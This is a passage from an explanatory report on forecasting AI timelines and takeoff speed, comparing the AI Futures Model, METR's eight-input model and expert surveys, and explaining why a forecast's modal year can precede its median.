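The project estimated how quickly taste improves by looking at how fast AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. This indirect evidence had a large effect. With median inputs, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last in the earlier *AI 2027* takeoff model, but takes 1.2 times as long in the new model if taste is all that improves.

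Suppose the first doubling takes six months (a figure chosen only for illustration). At a ratio of 0.7, five doublings take 17 months, and infinitely many take 20. At a ratio of 1.2, five doublings take 45 months, and taste alone does not produce an explosion.

The uncertainty around the median is large. In 38% of the December 2025 simulations with Lifland's inputs, successive doublings of research speed got shorter, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Chan and colleagues' 76%, which concerns doublings of software quality.

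A run without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence, because compute keeps growing and coding keeps improving. And a run with one can take years if the first doublings are slow. The chances of getting from AC to ASI within a given time therefore differ from the 38%:

| AC to ASI takes less than | Model with Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26% | 30% |
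| 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland thought that undiscovered mistakes in the model would, on balance, make its takeoffs too fast. He shortened them anyway to account for automated chip production, and because he expected companies with vast AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer experiments. The adjustment is much larger at three years than at one because factories take time to build.

Because it lets compute grow, the new model also gives less probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than the *AI 2027* model, which held compute fixed. Kokotajlo trusted the new model less for takeoff than for timelines. In December 2025 he expected little new evidence on takeoff within a year, and thought that the choice of equations mattered more than the values put into them.

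### The August 2026 changes

Until August 2026, the model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI with new algorithms. The updated version simulates the leading company's training run, so a better algorithm helps only once a model has been trained with it. Lifland and colleagues report that this change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. With either Kokotajlo's or Lifland's inputs, the updated model produces a "somewhat slower takeoff".

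New evidence about research taste had the opposite effect. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which was developing a test of research taste, suggested that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of a top researcher's advantage over a median one from 3.7x to 4x. Halstead chose 2.69 and 4.35x. Kokotajlo kept his existing estimates of 3 and about 4x. The results were still unpublished, and AI's taste may be strongest on tasks with checkable answers.

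Halstead then set upper and lower limits on the model's output for the time from AC to TED-AI. To allow for automated chip production, he capped this time in each simulated future at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each option. To allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of, he gave each future a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. Nobody had thought of the retraining delay until shortly before, and Lifland and colleagues cite it as an example of what a tidy mathematical model can miss.

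### Counting workers or measuring taste

Davidson and Houlden approach the same period differently in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. According to the AI Futures Project, they look mainly at how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. They then adjust their estimate upwards, because better software also makes AI more capable at the same level of compute, and convert all the gains into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel.

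Davidson and Houlden's method stays close to the feedback law and centres on r. Its advantage is that researchers have measured efficiency for years but have only begun to measure research taste. The AI Futures Project objects that the number of parallel workers is a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. The AI Futures Model also lets compute grow during takeoff, and it simulates the period before full automation, so it can calculate starting conditions that Davidson and Houlden had to add by hand.

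The AI Futures Project says its model makes fast takeoffs less likely than its predecessor did, mainly because it uses a new method to estimate whether the doublings shorten. It is unclear which method is more accurate, since nobody has yet observed an AI company that does its research without people.

### Will experiments run short of compute?

The feedback law leaves out compute for experiments altogether. Cunningham and colleagues show where a shortage would enter. They describe the loop in terms of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if

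direct effect of A on new improvements + effect of A through AI's help with research > 1

In Chan and colleagues' equation, the direct effect is 1 − β, or −0.01, and the effect through AI's help is λ, or 1.40, for a total of 1.39. A shortage of compute would only have to weaken the second effect by more than 28% for the total to fall below 1 and the acceleration to stop. If AI researchers and experiments are hard to substitute for one another, each extra batch of AI researchers contributes less, and the second effect keeps shrinking as the workforce grows.

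Whitfill and Wu studied whether this would prevent an explosion. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Better algorithms wouldn't remove this obstacle, because they reduce the compute a given experiment needs but make the largest runs more powerful by the same factor. An experiment at a tenth of the largest scale would still use a tenth of the compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could never run more such experiments.

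Researchers can sometimes avoid experiments at that scale. They already use very small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, and a large AI workforce might find better ways to do so. Some improvements need no experiments at all. But small runs may reveal little about methods that work only at large scale, and Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The AI Futures Model already includes a limit on experiments, though its developers were very unsure how strong to make it.

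Other shortages could weaken the loop in the same way. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. AI systems can produce their own training data for AI research by trying changes and seeing which ones work, but in fields like biology, getting results is slow and expensive. There is no direct evidence on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

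Companies or governments could also slow the loop by assigning AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues find that diverting a constant share only delays the explosion. Diverting half multiplies the wait by about 2.6. To turn the explosion into steady exponential growth, the diverted share must rise with capability, reaching 47% when software is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

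### Does retraining rule out an explosion?

Each round of the loop takes time, because an improved algorithm adds nothing to the workforce until a company has trained and deployed a model that uses it. Ord argues that this delay, which he calls the generation time, largely determines how explosive growth can be. If every round takes three months, only a finite number fit into any period, so A stays finite however large each improvement is. A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of each round shrinks rapidly towards zero.

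Li and colleagues prove the same for their version of the feedback law. If research effort depends on the software of some months earlier, any fixed delay, however short, prevents A from reaching infinity, whatever the value of r.

Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. Once software is a thousand times better than at the start, it becomes a million times better 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better 6.4 months after that. At today's pace it would improve less than threefold in the same time. Ord regards curves that grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite as a neglected category. The usual power-law equation can't produce them, so a modeller who uses it assumes that faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity.

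Retraining therefore removes the infinity, which nobody expected in practice, and delays the explosion without ruling it out. The length of the delay is uncertain, because companies can improve an existing model repeatedly without repeating the main training run, and more efficient training could shorten the runs. Li and colleagues' proof doesn't apply if some improvements take effect immediately. Chan and colleagues think it's unclear how far either workaround can go.

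### Is the loop already strong enough?

Most of these models describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the feedback loop between AI and AI research could already sustain an acceleration without growth in staff or compute. That would require each extra point of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on the speed-ups engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

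Leading systems improve by about 15 points a year. At that pace, research productivity would have to multiply by eight each year to meet the threshold, while the estimate implies that it multiplies by about 3.6. The loop was therefore well short of sustaining itself. Progress can still speed up below the threshold, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, because AI's help adds to the gains from growing compute.

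Cunningham and colleagues describe the 9% as a rough estimate. The true figure may be lower, because the estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own speed, which have the problems described earlier. But they see ample evidence that the return per point has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The estimate is also consistent with an r above 1, because r describes what happens once people no longer limit the pace.

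Crossing the threshold might also affect less than the word "explosion" suggests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a benchmark, from the broad abilities the rest of the economy needs. AI could rapidly improve at the kinds of research that raise its narrow abilities, while its usefulness elsewhere grows much more slowly. An acceleration may also be temporary, because the elasticities can fall again when some input runs short.

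AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

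## Do simpler models and expert panels agree?

One way to test the AI Futures Model is to compare its dates with those from a much smaller model and from experts who use no model. The smaller model gives roughly the same dates. Most expert panels give later ones, but they are usually forecasting different events.

### METR's model with eight inputs

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR spent about 15 hours building a reduced version of the AI Futures Model. He left out time horizons and research taste, and kept two equations:

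dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As in the earlier formula for uplift, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so L is divided by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and compute help, and β has the same meaning as in the feedback law. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows.

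| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of research output, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined effect of labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
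| Compute | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x, slowing to 1.25x by 2058 |

The slowness of automation, the least familiar input, determines how much effective compute has to grow to take automation from 50% to 73%. The growth needed is 4.5-fold at a value of 1.5 and 67-fold at 4.2. Kwa calls his values educated guesses, based on other timelines models and on asking around.

The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in the second half of 2032 (the note gives both "mid-2032" and "late 2032"). Most runs reach that level in the early to mid-2030s. By 2035, AI software in most runs is between a thousand and ten million times more efficient, and research output has grown 300-fold to 3,000-fold. The dates depend most on β and the slowness of automation. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and the median moves to 2036 only if the slowness is above 3.6.

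The model is small enough to work through by hand. The next table does so with every input in the middle of its range.

| Start of year | Tasks automated | People per remaining task, compared with no automation | Growth of software efficiency during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 1.6x | 4.5x |
| 2027 | 59% | 2.4x | 4.3x |
| 2028 | 77% | 4.3x | 4.3x |
| 2029 | 89% | 8.7x | 3.6x |
| 2030 | 94% | 16x | 3.1x |
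| 2031 | 97% | 30x | 2.8x |
| 2032 | 98% | 54x | 2.7x |
| 2033 | 99% | 95x | |

In the central case, automation becomes almost complete without an intelligence explosion. It reaches 99% around the start of 2033, but software progress is slower by then than in 2026. Extra labour has little effect in this model because α is only about 0.2, so putting a hundred times as many people on each remaining task multiplies research output by only 2.7. Research output grows about 600-fold by 2035, with compute contributing a factor of about 110, automation 3 and extra staff less than 2.

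Kwa deliberately made the model cautious by assuming that AI never does all of the research, that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, and that growth can't become superexponential. He warns that the model covers only timelines, because superhuman research taste could make takeoff much faster than the equations allow. The model also leaves out AI's effect on the wider economy, and he can't test it on the past because AI automated very little research before 2025.

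### Detail or simplicity?

Kwa mainly criticizes the AI Futures Model for relying far too much on one of its 33 inputs, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. He says changing this input could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks researchers have defined time horizons too loosely to determine the input's value, and that rough estimates of coding uplift would give a much narrower range of dates. The AI Futures Project reached a similar view in August 2026, when it made uplift its preferred method.

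Mistakes are also easier to find in a small model. An outsider can check two equations in an afternoon, whereas the interpolation error in the *AI 2027* model went unnoticed at first. Kwa adds that complex models are more prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in past data that won't recur.

But an uncertain input is still uncertain when a model leaves it out. Kwa's model gives a narrow range of dates partly because he assumed only one shape for the growth of automation. He also draws his inputs from triangular distributions, which give zero probability to values outside a fixed range, so the model can't produce the very slow futures behind Lifland's 90th percentile.

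Some questions also require detail. A model that leaves out research taste can't be used to estimate how long AI takes to get from automated coding to superintelligence. Kwa accepts that the world's complexity makes some of the larger model's detail necessary.

The two teams also disagree about how labour and compute combine. Kwa multiplies them, so unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Lifland finds that implausible and treats each as a limit on the other. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold in the years that matter, so the choice of formula has little effect on most runs.

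Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict a superhuman AI researcher before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His model agrees with the larger one, but this is limited support for his conclusion because he borrowed the larger model's structure and many of its assumptions. Kwa's stall scenario is one in which compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030 and companies find no new way to turn resources into better AI. This is a large exception, because anyone who expects that scenario can accept his equations and still reject his date.

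### What expert panels forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. In this survey, it asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists.

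The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

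These dates leave out the 20% of futures in which the panel doesn't agree by 2100. Including them gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the 80% chance of agreement by 2100 and the dates are medians of separate answers.

The panel also expected slower near-term progress than the modellers did. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. That increase is 2.4 doublings, which would take about ten months if the horizon doubled every four months, or 17 months at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. The median expert therefore expected the trend to slow very soon.

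Panellists can't study each question for long. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, though they also wrote long explanations of their answers.

The research group AI Impacts runs a much larger survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

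AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median date for HLMI among the 1,580 respondents was 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey.

The sample may not represent the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI, which would make the dates too early, though other known biases would make them too late. AI Impacts' *Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* reports that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner and were less likely to respond. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented as well, because those companies now publish less.

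Their absence could matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they have also built their careers on the expectation of rapid progress.

The median date was much earlier, 2030, in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an online survey open to anyone. The project also calls its milestone HLMI but defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. People who choose to take a survey from the group behind *AI 2027* may also expect faster progress than most.

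### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asks about every milestone in two ways. Half the respondents give the years by which they think it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half estimate the chance that it happens within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers should trace the same curve, but in 2023 the first group's 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away and the second group's was 34.

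Grace and colleagues combine both groups to get 2047. The first wording alone would have given about 2040, and the second about 2057. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. Dates from different surveys are comparable only if the surveys asked in the same way, as AI Impacts does by repeating its questions almost unchanged.

Another change of wording has an even larger effect. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when this will be true of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. Yet the median date for occupations was 69 years after the one for tasks in the 2023 survey (2116 versus 2047) and 56 years after it in the 2024 survey (2098 versus 2042).

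Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but two differences between the questions could matter. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before estimating when all occupations could be automated, respondents also had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have led them to give later dates.

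Survey answers can also be mistaken for probabilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described events. It first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. The critic titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, and the institute revised its wording and noted the change in an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

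For example, suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 15% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. She should then predict that 21.5% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%), more than twice her own 10% probability of rapid progress.

The 2026 AGI question avoids this error because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the forecast is still for the date of that agreement, which could come years after the system is built if panellists are slow to accept that it meets the definition.

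### Asking about the explosion directly

Few surveys cover an intelligence explosion, and the AI Impacts survey covers only what would follow HLMI. In 2023, its respondents judged the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Asked separately how soon after HLMI AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within two years and 60% within thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent didn't expect an explosion but thought one quite possible.

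In a pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters.

Bengio and colleagues put the recent growth of training compute at 5x a year and that of algorithmic efficiency at 2x to 6x, so effective compute grew at least 10x a year. Tripling the pace of progress would mean fitting six years of that growth, a factor of at least a million, into two years, which requires growth of at least 1,000x a year. In the central run of Kwa's model, effective compute never grows faster than about 12x a year. Someone could therefore accept his date for 99% automation and still doubt that progress will ever become three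 times as fast.

The forecasters also gave estimates assuming that AI had already outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median then rose to 18%, while the experts' was almost unchanged at 20.5%. Bengio and colleagues report a rise to 18%, but this applies only to the superforecasters. The two groups' medians were now close, so they had disagreed mainly about whether AI would reach that level in time. METR calls the results only suggestive because there were just 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

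In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers on when AI would be able to improve itself with little human help. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26% thought it already could, another 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. The poll is small, and its definition is so vague that one respondent could count today's coding agents while another counts only a system that needs no people.

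### Which event does each date belong to?

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| METR, eight-input model | AI can do 99% of AI research tasks | Median of 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, open survey | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | Median of 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
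| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' 2024 survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task, including physical ones | Median of 2042 |
| Portfolio, on the same survey | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Median of 2098 |
| METR, pilot study | Six years of progress in two, before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
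| Playtech, on the Cybernews poll | AI improves itself with little human help | 26% say already, 21% within two years |

Only the pilot study gives a probability for a clearly defined acceleration by a specific date, and even that acceleration falls short of an intelligence explosion.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between the modellers and the panels, because AI Impacts' HLMI requires robots and automating AI research doesn't. They can't explain all of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI also leaves out physical work and resembles the AI Futures Project's TED-AI, yet the institute's experts gave only about a 20% chance of reaching AGI by 2039. If Kwa is right that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it, these experts must think a stall or slowdown is likely, or expect several years to pass between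 automating AI research and automating the rest of office work.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years. According to the article, no group is especially reliable, and their forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

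## Why can the most likely year differ from the median?

Most of the dates compared so far are medians, but the best-known date in the field is a mode, the single most likely year. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's modal year for the intelligence explosion was 2027 and his median was 2028. The two dates are consistent because forecasts of arrival dates are nearly always skewed to the right, with an early peak and a long tail of later dates that makes the median later than the mode.

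### Why the long tail is on the right

If a forecaster's median for a milestone is five years away, the milestone can come at most five years earlier than that, because it hasn't happened yet, but it can come decades later.

Multiplying uncertain inputs, as the simple uplift model does, further stretches the distribution toward later years. If the true doubling time is half the estimate, a five-year wait shrinks to 2.5 years, but if it is twice the estimate, the wait grows to ten. Both errors are a factor of two, but the first moves the date 2.5 years earlier and the second moves it five years later.

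Crowd forecasts can also peak years before their median. In spring 2025, the AGI forecasts on the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold both peaked around the end of 2027, with medians in 2031.

### A lognormal example

The lognormal distribution is a standard way to describe such a wait. The logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. The distribution has two parameters, the median wait m and the log-spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm.

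Suppose that a forecaster at the start of 2026 has a median wait of 5 years and a log-spread of 1. One standard deviation then multiplies or divides the wait by e, about 2.72, so 68% of her futures lie between 1.8 and 13.6 years. Three formulas give the peak, the median and the mean:

- peak of the density curve: m × e^(−σ²) = 5 / 2.72 = 1.8 years, or late 2027
- median: m = 5 years, or the start of 2031
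- mean: m × e^(σ²/2) = 5 × 1.65 = 8.2 years, or early 2034

The most likely year comes before the median because the probability of later dates is spread over more years. The chance of a wait between 2.5 and 5 years is 26%, and so is the chance of a wait between 5 and 10 years. The second period is twice as long, so an average year in it is half as likely to contain the milestone.

| Year | Chance that the milestone arrives | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
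|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 2027 | 12.6% | 18.0% |
| 2028 | 12.5% | 30.5% |
| 2029 | 10.7% | 41.2% |
| 2030 | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| 2031 | 7.2% | 57.2% |
| 2032 | 5.9% | 63.2% |
| 2033 | 4.9% | 68.1% |
| 2034 | 4.1% | 72.2% |
| 2035 | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Later | 24.4% | |

In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely year, with a probability of about one in eight, but there is an 82% chance that the milestone comes later.

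The mean is later than the median because the slowest futures add so many years to the average. In about 69% of the futures, the intelligence explosion happens before the mean date. Other distributions can have an infinite mean, as the feedback law did when its returns ratio was uncertain.

A forecaster who becomes less certain, without changing her median, has to move her mode earlier:

| Log-spread | Peak | Median | Mean |
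|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Late 2029 | Start of 2031 | Late 2031 |
| 1 | Late 2027 | Start of 2031 | Early 2034 |
| 1.5 | Mid-2026 | Start of 2031 | Mid-2041 |

So an early mode can be a sign of doubt as easily as a sign of confidence in fast progress.

The mode also isn't affected by how late the milestone arrives in the slow futures. If the forecaster adds a 20% chance that it never arrives and scales down her other probabilities in proportion, her median becomes almost two years later, November 2032. The probability of 2027 falls to 10.1%, but 2027 is still her modal year.

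The most likely year and the median both change as time passes without the milestone. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, the forecaster has to rule out 2026 and 2027. Her most likely year becomes 2028, with a probability of 15%, and her median becomes April 2032, even if she has learned nothing else.

### A fragile statistic

In the example, 2027 leads 2028 by a tenth of a percentage point. A simulation of 5,000 runs, the number Lifland used to test his May 2025 changes, would have a random error of about 0.7 points in that difference, so 2028 would lead in more than four out of ten such simulations. Separating the two years reliably would take about a million runs.

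The modal period also depends on how the forecaster divides up the calendar:

| Width of the bins | Most likely bin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a year | October to December 2027 | 3.3% |
| Calendar year | 2027 | 12.6% |
| Twelve months starting in June | June 2027 to May 2028 | 13.0% |
| Two years, counted from 2026 | 2028 and 2029 | 23.2% |
| Two years, counted from 2027 | 2027 and 2028 | 25.1% |
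| Five years, counted from 2026 | 2026 to 2030 | 50.0% |

Two-year bins starting in 2026 put 2027 in the same bin as 2026, which is an unlikely year, so the most likely bin doesn't contain 2027. Changing the bins doesn't move the median, which stays at the start of 2031.

The mode can also jump when a forecaster combines two models. Suppose that a fast model and a slow model give these probabilities, invented for illustration:

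| Year | Fast model | Slow model | 35% fast, 65% slow | 30% fast, 70% slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| 2028 | 40% | 0% | **14.0%** | 12.0% |
| 2029 | 25% | 0% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| 2030 | 10% | 5% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| 2031 | 5% | 10% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| 2032 | 0% | 15% | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| 2033 | 0% | 20% | 13.0% | **14.0%** |
| 2034 | 0% | 15% | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| 2035 | 0% | 10% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
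| Later | 0% | 25% | 16.3% | 17.5% |

Reducing the fast model's weight by five percentage points moves the most likely year from 2028 to 2033, but the median moves by only about four months and stays in 2032.

The April 2025 timelines model was a mixture of this kind, with equal weight on exponential and superexponential growth. Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he wasn't sure the data supported this, and many others disagreed. (In the newer model he puts about 90% on superexponential growth.) At his median inputs, and before any speed-up from AI assistance, exponential runs took about twice as long as superexponential ones. The two groups of dates overlap because the other inputs also vary, but the weight he chose as a compromise still affects which year is most likely.

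### The date at the median inputs

Modellers also report a fourth statistic, the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value. People easily mistake this for the median date. Calculating it takes one run instead of thousands and produces a single trajectory that a website can draw as a line.

The result can differ from the median of the simulations. Suppose that an AI has to cross two gaps, one after the other, and that each gap takes 1, 2 or 6 years with equal probability. The median for each gap is 2 years, so the run with median inputs gives 4 years. The full set of nine equally likely combinations looks like this:

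| | Second gap takes 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First gap takes 1 year** | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| **2 years** | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| **6 years** | 7 | 8 | 12 |

In order, the totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years. The median is 7, so a forecaster who starts at the beginning of 2026 has a median date of early 2033. Using the median length for each gap instead gives early 2030. The dates differ because each gap has only a one-in-three chance of taking 6 years, but there is a five-in-nine chance that at least one of them does.

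The difference can go the other way if the two gaps are alternative routes and the AI needs to cross only one, because the faster route then decides the date. The median inputs would still give 2 years, but five of the nine combinations would take only 1 year. When a model mostly multiplies its inputs, the two dates can agree, as they did for the 27 combinations in the simple uplift model.

Some inputs have no median. In the April 2025 model, for example, the shape of growth is a choice between formulas, so anyone who runs the model with median inputs has to pick one. With Lifland's median inputs, the time-horizon version gives January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the formula. His simulations mixed the formulas, and their median lies between those two dates.

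| Statistic | How to get it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Modal year | Find the year with the most arrivals | Depends on the bins, and neighbouring years may be almost as likely |
| Median date | Find when half of all the runs have arrived | Moves later if the chance of "never" grows |
| Mean date | Average the dates of all the runs | A few very slow runs can dominate it, and it doesn't exist if some runs never arrive |
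| Date at the median inputs | Run the model once with every input at its median | Can fall well before or after the median date |

### Why the scenario kept 2027

The team began the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. According to Lifland on AXRP, Kokotajlo thought that AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. He thought companies had done little training on such tasks, so increasing it by a few factors of ten might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI systems would take until after 2027 to reach the top score if trends continued.

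In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028, mainly because the argument behind the benchmarks-and-gaps model had convinced him. The scenario was nearly finished by then, and Lifland says that moving its events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the published timelines model mostly explained the team's reasoning and did not set the story's dates.

Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, acknowledged this in its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". It says the scenario kept 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because changing it "would be annoying". Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, had a later median and suggested reading the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a 20% chance of events going at least that fast. A year that early in the distribution can still be the mode. In the lognormal example, the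 curve peaks at the 16th percentile.

Many readers saw only the title of AI 2027. Some who later learned the medians (2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland) asked why the team hadn't set the story in 2029 or 2030, and one called the choice of the most likely year a bit disingenuous. These readers also feared that if 2027 passed without an intelligence explosion, the public would dismiss the whole warning, including the part about later years.

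The scenario's wording could add to the confusion. It describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during 2027. The AI Futures Project calls this "roughly our median guess", while allowing that it could happen up to about five times slower or faster. This estimate is for the pace of takeoff once it begins, but a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of the date.

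Lifland thought it was fair to set a scenario at the mode as long as the mode fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team was open about it. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not the team's average, and the other authors considered 2027 plausible enough. Kokotajlo had given the later median in the first footnote and had explained the difference between mode and median to a journalist. He hadn't expected the difference to matter so much to people. Lifland has since conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's.

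The choice of 2027 in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is easier to defend than the way it was presented. A concrete story has to happen in some year, and people may want to prepare for an early date even if a later one is more likely. But a footnote can't correct a title that nearly a million people saw in the first few weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not add a note to the foreword until 22 November 2025. It said that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

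Building a plot from modes also leaves out surprises. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for the next month will never include it, yet it has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. The team tried to avoid such an unnaturally smooth story, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprises. Leaving them out tends to make a story too fast, because war, regulation or a collapse in investment can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up.

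### The news reports of January 2026

The AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December 2025, and several newspapers soon reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. The Daily Mirror's headline promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". On 27 January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, sorted the mistakes by outlet:

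| Mistake | Outlets |
|---|---|
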